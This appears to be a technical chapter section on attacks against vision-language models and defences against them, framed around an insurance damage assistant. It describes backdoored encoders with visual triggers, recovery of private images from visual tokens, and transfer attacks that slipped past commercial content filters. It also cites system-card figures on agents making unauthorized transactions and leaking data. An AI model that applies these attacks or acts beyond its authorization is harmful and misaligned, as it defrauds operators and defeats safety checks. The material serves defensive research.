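The attackers described so far read or imitated a component and then altered an input. An attacker who can change the component itself has a much easier task. Suppose someone publishes a copy of CLIP trained to give the embedding of a wreck to any photograph with a small yellow dot in one corner. All other photographs get their normal embeddings, so the copy passes ordinary tests. Security researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the dot its trigger. *BadEncoder* (2021) introduced the attack for image classifiers built on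 a tampered encoder, and the BadVision attack (2025) applied the idea to vision-language models.

An attacker who plants a backdoor trains the encoder until the trigger produces the wanted embedding, so they don't have to search for a small change that satisfies the third premise. The insurer then unknowingly helps satisfy the fourth premise by training its private projector and language model to describe photographs of real wrecks correctly. This training also teaches them what to write when the yellow dot produces the same embedding.

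Unlike the claimant, who only needs to read a file that developers download, this attacker needs write access to one. Comparing the file's checksum with the original publisher's would expose a doctored copy, but not a backdoor that the publisher added. Freezing the encoder preserves the backdoor. Retraining may weaken it, but light retraining often changes an encoder very little.

If the insurer hides which encoder it uses, a claimant has more trouble preparing an adversarial image. This secrecy does not protect against a backdoor, because anyone who knows the trigger can add the dot and see whether a larger payment arrives. A component-level threat model therefore needs separate entries for "can read the encoder" and "can change the encoder".

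### Systems with no separate encoder

Fuyu and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model have no vision encoder for an attacker to download. But the tokens that enter their language models contain nearly raw image data, which puts private images at risk.

The three-pixel example shows why. Suppose that a linear layer outputs three sums:

(x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃, x₁ + x₃) = (0.7, 0.8, 0.5)

Adding the first and third sums, subtracting the second and halving the result gives x₁ = 0.2. The other pixels follow, so the image was (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Anyone who sees the three outputs and knows the formula can recover the image.

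*The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (June 2026) tested a version of this on real systems. The attacker can read the visual tokens that a company stores, logs or sends between machines, but not the original image. The attacker knows the type of token and trains a decoder on similar images, without using the target model's weights during the attack. The researchers made document pages with random five-character access codes and counted how many codes the attacker recovered exactly.

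| System | Separate encoder? | First test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | No | 21 of 24 | 42 of 48 |
| Fuyu | No | 22 of 24 | 46 of 48 |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 0 of 24 | 0 of 48 |
| InternVL | Yes | 0 of 24 | 0 of 48 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | Not tested | 0 of 48 |

The attack almost always located the code on the page, even in the systems with encoders, where the only step that failed was reading the code.

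The researchers attribute much of the leakage to how finely the tokens divide the image. When they merged Gemma 4's 12-by-22 grid of tokens into a 6-by-11 grid, the attacker recovered no codes. When they kept the full grid but cut each token from 3,840 numbers to 1,152, the attacker still recovered 16 of 24 codes, although the total amount of data was about the same as in the merged grid. Horizontal detail mattered most, because letters in a line of text stand side by side. Adding noise to the tokens or storing them at lower precision barely helped, leaving 18 and 19 codes readable.

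Grid width complicates the comparison with encoders. The researchers list a grid only 10 tokens wide for Qwen3-VL's final visual output, and the attacker recovered no complete codes from Gemma 4 at a width of 11, so the coarse grid might explain Qwen3-VL's result. LLaVA-1.5's grid is 24 tokens wide, which rules out that explanation, so its encoder does seem to have made the text harder to recover.

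Vision-language models with encoders can read documents, so their tokens must carry some information about the text, even if it is harder to recover. An attacker who steals tokens from a system built on a public model could feed them into that model's own language model and prompt it for the page's text. The decoders in the study were trained on only 96 pages in the first test and 192 in the larger one, while the language model was trained on far more. A zero in the table therefore shows only that one attack failed, and a company shouldn't treat stored tokens as harmless just because an encoder produced them.

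Removing the encoder makes misperception attacks harder to prepare when the whole model is private, because the claimant no longer has a public component to practise on. They would have to use a substitute model and rely on the attack transferring to the insurer's. However, Gemma 4's weights are public, so anyone can compute gradients from the model's reply back to the pixels, without having to guess what a private language model will do with an embedding. If the insurer fine-tuned Gemma 4 in secret, the claimant would still have the original version of the entire assistant, rather than only its encoder as before.

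The resizing routine would remain as well, because a large photograph still has to shrink to fit Gemma 4's token limit.

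## Making the encoder harder to attack

An encoder shared by many systems can protect them as well as expose them. If no change to an input within the perturbation budget moves the encoder's embeddings far, every system built on it becomes harder to mislead, in principle without anyone retraining a language model.

A replacement encoder has to resist alterations while giving ordinary photographs nearly the same embeddings as before, because the projector and language model were trained to use those. To see how both are possible, suppose that neighbouring pixels a and b always have equal values in real photographs. A fragile encoder outputs 5a − 4b, and a steady one outputs (a + b)/2. On every real photograph both output the pixels' shared value, so a language model would work equally well with either. But the fragile encoder's output depends heavily on the difference between a and b, which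 an attacker can create. If the attacker may change each pixel by 0.1, raising a and lowering b moves the fragile encoder's output by 0.9, while no allowed change moves the steady encoder's output by more than 0.1.

### Training with labels and without

Adversarial training, the standard defence, searches for the most damaging alteration of each training image and then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the damage. Mao and colleagues adapted it to CLIP in a method called TeCoA, which uses labelled photographs from ImageNet. CLIP's text network turns each label k into an embedding Tₖ. If y is the correct label of photograph x, and z is an altered version of x, training adjusts the encoder E to reduce

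max over z within ε of x:  −log [ exp cos(E(z), T_y) / Σₖ exp cos(E(z), Tₖ) ]

This loss is small if the image stays closer to its own label than to the others even after the worst alteration. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of such methods, ordinary adversarial training destroys CLIP's ability to sort unfamiliar images because it breaks the link between images and text, and TeCoA uses the text in training again to preserve that link.

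*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with using a TeCoA encoder in a vision-language model. TeCoA training considers only ImageNet's labels, so it can distort the embeddings of anything those labels don't cover, such as a scratched bumper. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, but the rest of the system uses the unnormalized embedding.

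Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy E₀ of the original encoder and trains E to reduce

max over z within ε of x:  ‖E(z) − E₀(x)‖²

If this loss reached zero, the new encoder would map the clean photograph and every allowed alteration of it to CLIP's embedding of the clean photograph. The existing projector and language model could then use the new encoder as it is.

Researchers are still refining these objectives. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PMG-AFT, which combines a labelled task with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The paper's own method limits how far an embedding may drift from the original and uses CLIP's text encoder to adapt the limit to each image.

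### One training step

A FARE training step takes 128 photographs and has three parts:

1. The frozen copy computes the original embedding of each clean photograph.
2. With the new encoder's weights held fixed, projected gradient descent takes 10 steps of 1/255 to find an alteration, within a budget of 4/255, that moves the embedding as far as possible from the original.
3. With the altered photographs held fixed, the training procedure changes the encoder's weights slightly to bring their embeddings back towards the originals.

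In the two-pixel example, the fragile encoder starts with weights of 5 and −4. For a photograph with a = b = 0.5, the original output is 0.5. The worst alteration is a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, which gives 1.4. One gradient step on the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, changes the weights to 4.89 and −4.07. The clean photograph now gives 0.41, which is too low, and the worst alteration becomes a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. A second step changes the weights to 4.97 and −3.95. The clean output is then 0.51, close to the original, and the attacker can move the output by 0.89 instead of 0.90.

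FARE makes about 20,000 such steps over two passes through ImageNet. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that this takes about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. TeCoA originally used a weaker search, with only two steps and a budget of 1/255, and made ten passes through the data. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses Schlarmann and colleagues' settings for TeCoA too, because they work better.

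FARE's loss covers only the class token, which looks risky because LLaVA reads the patch tokens and the strongest encoder-only attacks target them. Schlarmann and colleagues report that including every token used more memory and computation without improving the results. The patch tokens evidently gain some protection anyway, since the class token is computed from them.

### What the retrained encoders gain

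Mei and colleagues tested two adversarially trained encoders, TeCoA and FARE, with VEAttack, which needs only an encoder's weights. They put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and scored the model's captions on COCO. The attack's perturbation budget was 8/255, twice the budget used to train either encoder.

| Images made on | System with CLIP | System with TeCoA | System with FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
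| None (unaltered) | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

When the attacker uses the system's own encoder, the score falls to 3.7 with CLIP, 25.3 with TeCoA and 48.6 with FARE. On unaltered images, the developer gives up 27.2 points by choosing TeCoA and 13.1 by choosing FARE. (The TeCoA system's 92.2 under attack is not an improvement on 88.3, because the clean scores come from a larger set of images.)

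Images made on TeCoA cut FARE's captioning score to 25.1, while the direct attack on FARE leaves it almost half of its original score. The direct attack missed much more damaging alterations within the same perturbation budget. An attacker can download both encoders and submit whichever images work better, so the lowest score in each column is the fairer measure. By that measure, FARE is no more robust than TeCoA, but it describes unaltered photographs better. A stronger attack might lower both scores further.

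Attacks through the whole model gave similar results. At 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues reduced LLaVA's caption score to 3.1 with CLIP, 35.3 with TeCoA and 40.9 with FARE. They had not retrained the projector or language model for either robust encoder. They also tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, using 25 images for each sentence and 10,000 attack steps per image. The attack always succeeded with CLIP and never with the versions of TeCoA and FARE trained at 4/255. A shorter attack would have made CLIP look safer, because 500 steps at 2/255 succeeded only 59.3% of the time.

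Like the tests on closed models, this doesn't settle the insurance case, because the claimant only needs the model to output "severe" instead of "light", not an unrelated sentence.

Measurements of the embeddings support the idea behind FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues altered 500 images by up to 4/255 and measured how far the resulting embeddings were from CLIP's clean embeddings. The average squared distance was 903.8 for CLIP, 335.0 for TeCoA and 81.9 for FARE. Without an attack, it was already 292.7 for TeCoA and 47.6 for FARE, which helps explain why the language model writes worse captions with TeCoA.

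### Why images made on a robust encoder transfer

Images made on CLIP hardly affect the system with FARE, which still scores 100.4, but images made on FARE cut the CLIP system's score to 38.7. Mei and colleagues compare this to a Möbius band, because a better defence also helps attackers make more effective images. They found the same pattern on systems with other encoders, at a budget of 16/255. MiniGPT-4's score fell from 96.7 to 55.2 with images made on CLIP, and to 8.9 with images made on FARE. Qwen-VL was less affected, falling from 138.5 to 131.2 with the CLIP images and 101.4 with the FARE images.

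Their explanation is that FARE ignores small, fine-grained noise, so an attack has to make large changes to the features that carry an image's meaning, which other encoders also respond to. As evidence, they report that over 100 attack steps, attack images made using FARE moved CLIP's patch tokens further than those made using CLIP itself.

That evidence fits the caption results badly. Images made on CLIP do much more damage to the CLIP system than images made on FARE, leaving a score of 3.7 compared with 38.7. If the images made on FARE move the tokens further but do less harm, the amount of movement can't determine the harm.

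The two-pixel encoders produce the same lopsided pattern without any unusually large movement. The best attack on the steady encoder raises both pixels by 0.1, which moves both encoders' outputs by 0.1. The best attack on the fragile encoder raises pixel a and lowers pixel b, which moves the fragile encoder's output by 0.9 and leaves the steady one's unchanged. Images made on the steady encoder therefore work on both, but images made on the fragile encoder still move its output the most, as with CLIP. This supports the explanation's claim about shared features, but not its claim about large movements.

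Transfer also depends on how closely the encoders are related, and FARE is a retrained copy of CLIP. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer with encoders that are not copies of CLIP, using attacks through the whole model at 8/255. Images made on a system with FARE cut the CLIP system's score from 126.5 to 44.9. Images made on a system with ViT-G, a separately trained encoder that is more robust than FARE, cut it only to 113.8. Images made on the CLIP system left the ViT-G system at 109.8, compared with 110.4 on clean images. Attacks still transferred better from ViT-G to CLIP than the reverse, but robustness alone did not produce images that transfer well.

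The two experiments used different attacks, so an encoder-only attack on ViT-G might transfer better. Similarity between encoders also can't fully explain the results, since MiniGPT-4 uses an encoder from outside the group of CLIP variants and FARE's images still ruined its captions.

The paradox is not a good reason to withhold robust encoders. An attacker targeting a system that uses the public CLIP encoder already has CLIP, which works better against that system than FARE does. FARE helps the attacker who lacks the target's encoder and needs a substitute. Mei and colleagues tested such an attack on ALBEF, a different model, in a search task that involved finding the right text for an image. Switching the substitute from CLIP to FARE raised the attack's success rate from 16.6% to 35.4%.

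### Robust training on a larger scale

Malik and colleagues argue that brief retraining limits how robust an encoder can become, because FARE has to stay close to CLIP. They used two large encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on billions of examples from the web and then on ImageNet. ViT-H has 632 million parameters and ViT-G has a billion, compared with 304 million for the CLIP encoder. These encoders don't reproduce CLIP's embeddings, so Malik and colleagues had to train LLaVA's projector and language model to work with them. A developer who chooses this approach can't just swap in a new encoder and leave everything else unchanged.

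The table gives scores before and after a strong attack through the whole model.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 75.7 | 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 66.6 | 28.9 | 33.4 | 9.7 |
| ViT-G | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 68.0 | 49.3 | 24.3 | 14.5 |

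At 4/255, the ViT-G system keeps 69% of its clean caption score and the FARE system keeps 30%. In a targeted test at 8/255 with three chosen sentences, the attack succeeded 12% of the time on the FARE system and never on the ViT-G system.

Part of ViT-G's advantage could come from retraining the language model, which could adapt to ViT-G but not to FARE. Another result suggests that this isn't the main reason. Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA around a smaller robust encoder trained only on ImageNet. Under a weaker attack (4/255), this version scored 53.5, below both FARE (61.1) and ViT-G (93.2). Retraining the rest of the system is therefore not enough, though a LLaVA retrained around FARE would have been a fairer comparison.

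These scores also depend on the attacker's effort. At the same budget, replacing the weaker attack with a more thorough one lowered ViT-G's score from 93.2 to 76.6 and FARE's from 61.1 to 35.1, and an even stronger attack could lower them further.

Malik and colleagues found that a system with two encoders was about as vulnerable to attack as its weaker encoder alone. They paired CLIP, which captures detail well, with the more robust ViT-G. The combined system scored 125.9 on clean images, almost the same as CLIP alone. Under the weaker attack at 4/255, it scored 18.1, compared with 93.2 for ViT-G and 12.4 for CLIP. Pairing ViT-G with FARE gave 64.8, again close to the weaker encoder's result. The language model processes both sets of tokens, so an attacker who corrupts one set can still mislead it.

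### What a robust encoder overlooks

The insurer would lose more accuracy than the caption scores show. Without an attack, ViT-G's accuracy on questions about text in images is 24.3 and CLIP's is 44.1, so an assistant built on ViT-G would probably misread more number plates and repair invoices. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested the encoders by themselves on a dataset of car models. CLIP named the right model 77.9% of the time, FARE 63.8% and TeCoA 37.9%. Alterations of up to 4/255 reduced FARE's accuracy to 12.7%.

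Making an encoder robust inevitably loses some detail. An encoder that treats all changes below 4/255 as meaningless must also ignore a real scratch that changes the pixels by less than that. A claimant with an honest photograph of light damage could then get a worse assessment because the insurer protected itself against dishonest claimants. Most visible damage changes pixels by much more, but the accuracy figures show that robust encoders lose some visible detail too.

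Fog also worsens captions more with robust encoders than with CLIP, which matters because car accidents often happen in fog. Malik and colleagues added simulated fog to COCO images at five levels of severity. Between the mildest and the worst, the caption score fell by 14% with CLIP, 57% with ViT-G and 84% with FARE. With loss of contrast, it fell by 31% with CLIP, 96% with ViT-G and 94% with FARE. The score held up better with ViT-G than with CLIP under JPEG compression, and slightly better under noise, so resistance to small pixel changes helps against some ordinary problems. It doesn't help with fog, which changes the whole picture at once.

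### What anyone can prove

All the results so far come from tests against particular attacks, so a better attack could overturn them. Certified defences come with a proof that no alteration within some limit can have more than a stated effect. The usual method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the outputs. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an encoder by averaging the embeddings of the noisy copies.

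Let Ê be the smoothed encoder and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the noisy copies and that of the clean image x, and let S = (1 + c)/2. For an altered image x′ at distance δ from x, Xia and colleagues prove that

cos( Ê(x′), E(x) ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − δ/σ ) − 1

as long as Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than δ/σ. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The guarantee is stronger when noise hardly affects the embedding. To achieve that without retraining the encoder, Xia and colleagues place a small network in front of it to remove noise and another behind it to correct the embedding.

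The distance δ is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, which makes the guarantee hard to compare with a limit on each pixel. Suppose that σ is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale and that c is 0.9. Then S is 0.95, and the theorem guarantees a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 for any alteration with δ up to

0.25 × (1.645 − 0.674) ≈ 0.24

The claimant may change all 338,688 colour values of a 336-pixel image by 4/255, which gives a δ of about 9.1, nearly 38 times the guaranteed distance of 0.24. That distance covers changes of 4/255 to only about 240 values. To cover changes of the full size at the same similarity, σ would have to be about 9.4. Noise that strong, more than nine times the entire brightness range, would obscure the photograph.

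These values of σ and c are illustrative, but other realistic values also leave a large gap. If an attacker can change the pixels by more than the guaranteed distance, the theorem no longer rules out a successful attack, though the attack may still fail. A working system also can't compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so it has to estimate it from a limited number of noisy copies, each of which requires another pass through the encoder.

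The guarantee is most useful for systems that compare embeddings directly. Xia and colleagues extend it to classification and image–text retrieval based on cosine similarity, so a system like the insurer's photo search could use it to defend against very small alterations. For the damage assistant, a cosine similarity of 0.5 still allows the embedding to turn by up to 60 degrees, and the theorem doesn't limit how the language model responds to that change. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* describes certification as best suited to single perception components, and certifying a whole system's replies as an open challenge.

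Xia and colleagues also report that smoothing protected vision-language models better than adversarial training did when they tested both against strong white-box attacks. This result may be more useful to the insurer than the theorem, but it covers only the attacks they ran. In a proper test of such a defence, the attacker has to optimize the image over many noise samples, because an alteration tuned to one sample may fail on the next.

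## Secrecy, independent checks and testing

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the machine and learns how it works. Only the key, which is easy to change, should need to be secret. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to computer systems. For the insurer, this means designing the assistant as if every claimant had a copy of its encoder.

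An encoder's weights work poorly as a secret key because the insurer can't change them without retraining, or at least retesting, the rest of the assistant, and because an attacker doesn't need the exact weights. A cipher key with one wrong digit normally produces nonsense, but some attacks developed on a substitute encoder still work if it resembles the insurer's. Keeping the weights private can make an attack less likely to succeed and increase the effort it takes, but the attack remains possible.

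### What a secret is worth

Wu and colleagues measured this effect in a defence for student classifiers built on a public teacher network, like those targeted in the 2018 attack. The student first identifies the person in a photograph. The defence then picks five small networks at random, each trained to tell that person from one other person, and rejects the photograph if any of these checkers classifies it as the other person. To make the checkers differ from the teacher, the researchers pruned them by deleting the parts that respond least to the two people concerned. The share deleted from each layer is kept secret so that an attacker can't build identical checkers.

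| What the attacker knows | Attack tested on | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | Student with five checkers | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| Everything except the pruning shares | Apparently one checker | 10.1% | 40.0% |
| Everything | Apparently one checker | 26.2% | 80.1% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows. Keeping the pruning shares secret reduced the success of targeted attacks by about three-fifths and of untargeted attacks by half. This helps, but a cipher that revealed 40% of its messages to people with the wrong key would be useless. The secret may also be easy to approximate. Wu and colleagues found that suitable shares fall within a small range and that more than half of the checkers can use the same ones.

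The paper concludes that the defence still works against an attacker who knows about it, since fooling five random checkers is harder than fooling one, but it gives no figure for that case. The 80.1% rate would fall to about 33% (0.801⁵) if the five checkers failed independently, and would not fall at all if they always failed together.

Lowering an attacker's success rate helps less when the attacker can try more often. At 26.2% per attempt, a claimant needs about four attempts on average, which takes two years at two claims a year. At 10.1%, it takes about five years. Someone who can test photographs privately doesn't have to wait. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, point out that even if a defence stops 95% of attempts, an attacker can test variants through a developer's interface or a private account and use only the one that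 works. With 15 independent tries, the attacker would have a 54% chance of at least one success. An insurer that relies on secrecy should therefore not offer customers a free preview of the damage report.

### Fine-tuning, an uncommon encoder or a closed endpoint

The insurer has three main ways to make the attacker's copy of the encoder less accurate. It can fine-tune the public encoder, choose an uncommon one, or stop selling embeddings from the encoder the assistant uses.

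The 2018 experiments showed that ordinary fine-tuning gives unpredictable protection. A developer can instead retrain the student specifically to move its internal features away from the teacher's, as the 2018 researchers proposed. Wu and colleagues compared this method with their own checkers and with randomly deleting pixels, against an attacker who knew nothing about the defence.

| Defence | Faces: accuracy | Faces: targeted | Faces: untargeted | Signs: accuracy | Signs: targeted | Signs: untargeted |
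|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 43.5% | 95.2% |
| Deleting random pixels | 49.0% | 4.8% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.9% |
| Moving features away from the teacher's | 95.1% | 20.6% | 79.0% | 94.0% | 8.4% | 62.7% |
| Five checkers | 91.6% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 92.9% | 5.6% | 8.1% |

Moving the features stopped most attempts to steer the classifier but few attempts to disrupt it. A fraudster who wants a particular answer needs an accurate copy, but a rough one is enough for a saboteur. Deliberate fine-tuning therefore protects the insurer better against fraud than against sabotage.

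The checkers did better on both, but they raised the time per photograph from 0.54 to 2.11 seconds on one processor core and added 3% to the memory. The insurer would have to adapt them, because they depend on a list of possible labels and the assistant writes free text. If the insurer reduced each report to light, moderate or severe, only two checkers would apply to a "severe" verdict, so choosing between them at random would add little.

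An uncommon encoder protects the insurer if attacks made on other encoders work poorly against it. In earlier tests, images made on CLIP barely affected a system built on the separately trained ViT-G. But an attacker can choose a better substitute, such as the robust encoder FARE. In tests by Mei and colleagues, images made on FARE cut the performance of another system, mPLUG-Owl2, by 33.5%.

Zhang and colleagues tested a case closer to the insurer's problem. They used only public CLIP encoders to alter product photographs, then asked six widely used models for buying advice. All six preferred an Apple Watch to a Samsung watch, but most switched after the researchers altered the Apple Watch picture by up to 4/255 to resemble a toy made of candy. In another test, all six chose a $50 watch over a $440 one after the researchers made the $50 watch resemble a Rolex. The researchers picked these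 pairs by hand, and a choice between two products is easier to reverse than a full description. Still, the candy-watch test stayed within the claimant's 4/255 limit and worked on most of the models without access to their encoders.

Closing the endpoint removes one way for attackers to practise, and practice helped them a great deal against Amazon's Titan. The insurer could keep its photo search but run it on a different encoder from the assistant's, or return matching photographs instead of embeddings. Running a second encoder costs much less than training a private one, so this is the cheapest of the three measures. Closing the endpoint does nothing against a claimant who already has the encoder's weights, and attacks that use no queries have improved greatly since the Titan experiment.

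### Why a filter with the same encoder misses the same images

Suppose the insurer adds a fraud filter that takes the assistant's embeddings as input. Like the language model in the three-pixel example, the filter can't distinguish two images that have the same embedding. If a photo of a scratched bumper has almost the same embedding as a photo of a real wreck, the filter will probably treat them the same way.

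The attack can work even if the filter doesn't use the same encoder as the attacker. Zhang and colleagues took ten images that two commercial content filters had blocked with average confidence above 98%. Using only public encoders, they made ten altered versions of each image, each resembling a different harmless picture. Neither filter flagged any of the 100 altered images, and both rated them harmless with about 91% confidence. Three closed image-generation systems had refused every original but accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered images, depending on the system and the kind of harmless picture. The filters' encoders are unknown, but the result shows that two products from different companies can fail on the same images.

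Web searches can fail in the same way. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of one public figure to resemble another, and Google's reverse image search returned results about the wrong person. A claims agent that looks up the same photograph online could therefore find false support for a mistake the photograph caused.

A check's value depends on how often it catches attacks that have already fooled the assistant. Suppose an alteration fools the assistant and the check 20% of the time each. Both fail together in 4% of cases if their failures are independent, but in 20% if the check fails whenever the assistant does. The insurer can estimate how often the check catches such attacks by running images that fooled the assistant through it. This is more informative than measuring the check's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

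### Where an independent check can get its information

A second encoder can help if it feeds a separate assistant, rather than the same language model, and the insurer pays only when both assistants agree. The fraudster then has to fool both. The two assistants are only partly independent, though, because the fraudster can prepare one image to fool several encoders at once. The rule also helps a saboteur, because any disagreement sends an honest claim to staff.

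Several views of one photograph are even less independent. *VALD* (2026) describes a defence that creates several mildly altered versions of an image, compares the model's replies to them and keeps what the replies have in common. According to the paper, when the same error appears in every view, the method can accept a wrong interpretation that the views seem to confirm.

A check can also use the pixels directly. An adversarial image still contains the original scene, which some parts of a system may recover. When the image generators accepted altered pictures, their output showed what was in the original. Zhang and colleagues suspect that acceptance depended on the embedding, while the generator used the visible content.

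Text in the picture can serve a similar purpose. An attack that altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article failed on every model because the models read the text. Attacks on pictures of medicine boxes needed a perturbation budget of 32/255. A number plate could help confirm which car is in the picture, though not how badly it is damaged.

Detailed replies can expose an attack too. After the researchers altered a picture of worn, unbranded shoes to resemble Nike Air Jordans, xAI's model Grok recommended them and named the wrong brand. The insurer could have the assistant state the car's make, colour and damaged parts, then check these against the policy and the earlier claims. A careful fraudster would then choose a wreck of the same make and colour, which leaves fewer possible targets.

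The most independent information comes from outside the image, such as a garage's inspection or the car's crash sensors, because changing the photograph can't alter it. Zhang and colleagues also mention cryptographic signatures that tie an image to the camera that took it. A signature would reveal later changes to the pixels, but not a sticker on the bumper or a photograph of a screen.

### A detector and the attackers who knew about it

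A detector tries to recognize altered images instead of describing them correctly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, built one on a frozen CLIP-style model. The detector works in three steps:

1. It compares the image's embedding with those of 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects.
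2. It makes three slightly shifted, blurred or otherwise changed copies of the image, and measures how much the embedding and the 70 similarities move.
3. It summarizes the results in 43 numbers, and a small network trained on clean and altered images turns these into a suspicion score.

The main measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Against projected gradient descent on one encoder, the detector scored between 98.0% and 98.9% on three sets of images. When trained on that attack and tested on four others, it still scored at least 90% with every encoder.

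Vashagh and Razavi-Far then let the attacker take the detector into account. The detector's average score over three attacks was 79.3% on one set of images and 83.8% on another. It still beat four older detectors, which averaged between 64.8% and 75.2% under the same conditions, but it ranked roughly one pair in five wrongly, compared with one in fifty or fewer in the earlier test. The two tests used somewhat different settings, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole drop. They also don't give the objective of the detector-aware attack, so a more determined attacker might lower the score further.

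The detector works even though it shares the encoder. The attacks in these tests only had to change the label that the model gave an image, which can leave the embedding unlike that of any ordinary photograph. An attack that matched a real wreck's embedding exactly would have the same similarity to all 70 prompts as the wreck, so 41 of the 43 numbers would be identical and only the two that depend on the changed copies could differ. Adding those two to the basic similarity statistics raised the score from 94.7% to 97.8% in one test, the largest gain from any single group. Attacks that use random crops and shifts to improve transfer probably make the embedding steadier under such changes, so they might defeat these two numbers as well.

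Even without an informed attacker, the insurer would face many false alarms. In the most detailed test, the detector caught 92.85% of altered images while flagging 5% of clean ones. If one claimant in a thousand submitted an altered photograph, then among 10,000 claims the detector would catch about nine of the ten altered photographs and flag about 500 honest ones. Staff could review the flagged claims, but the insurer could hardly refuse them automatically.

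Purifiers are meant to remove the alteration before the encoder receives the image. One common purifier, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that a developer can add a purifier without retraining anything, but that earlier purifiers were vulnerable to attackers who knew about them. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested DiffPure and two other defences that work while the system is in use. It found that they made attack images created using CLIP less successful, but could also make the system less accurate on clean images.

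Another approach, TTC, alters the incoming image to counter any changes an attacker has made (*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 overview). Existing defences of this type remain vulnerable to attacks designed to defeat them, according to *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025).

### Limiting what a wrong description can do

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explained in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* why no completely effective defence existed. Zhang and colleagues judge that current vision-language models remain vulnerable to the same basic transfer attacks as ten years ago. The insurer should therefore expect the assistant to misread some photographs, and should limit the consequences when it does.

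A payment cap limits what a fraudster can gain from any attack. If an altered photograph works one time in ten and the assistant can pay at most $500 on the basis of an image, each attempt is worth no more than $50 on average. A larger payment would need a second source, such as a garage's inspection. The insurer should also choose claims for staff review at random rather than by the assistant's confidence, because an alteration that changes the assistant's description may also raise its confidence. If staff review 10% of claims, a fraudster who files two a year has a 19% chance of at least one review.

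OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, gives some evidence that asking for confirmation helps. OpenAI tested agents on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without a policy on when to ask the user for approval, and in 7.4% with the policy. For Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy didn't reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

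These tests didn't involve adversarial images, which make confirmation harder. An agent that has misread a photograph may ask staff to approve a payment for "severe structural damage". If staff see only that description, they will probably approve the payment. They need to see the full-size photograph, and preferably the garage's estimate.

### How to test the assistant

A test should start with a dated threat model that covers each component. The tester should assume that the attacker knows the encoder unless the insurer has evidence to the contrary. The fact that the insurer has never named the encoder is weak evidence, because researchers have identified encoders from a product's replies. The evidence is stronger if the insurer trained the encoder privately, never released it and offers no endpoint for it, and if an outside team tried to identify it and failed.

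The tester should also know every defence. Wu and colleagues first found that attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against the whole defence. They then followed advice from Carlini and colleagues not to assume that a defence will stay secret, and found that an attacker who knew the defence could fool a checker 80.1% of the time. The first result alone would have made the defence look much safer.

Weaker tests can mislead because a defence may hide the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose the insurer rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a value of 0.54 leaves the rounded value at 0.5, so the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent then makes no progress, and the defence appears perfectly secure. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, and use the result to raise the value from 0.54 to 0.56. The encoder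 then receives 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the rounding has turned a change of 0.02 into one of 0.1.

Athalye and colleagues named this problem in the title of a 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* cites that paper and a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on the weakness of purifiers against informed attackers.

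The tester should try several attacks and count an image as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. Suppose one attack fools the assistant on images 1 to 30 of a set of 100, and another on images 21 to 50. Each has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 50 images. The tester should also include unaltered and randomly altered images as controls, and run the whole process through to the payment decision, including any filters and staff checks.

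The results should also show what happens over repeated attempts. OpenAI reports such a test for malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same measure would suit adversarial images.

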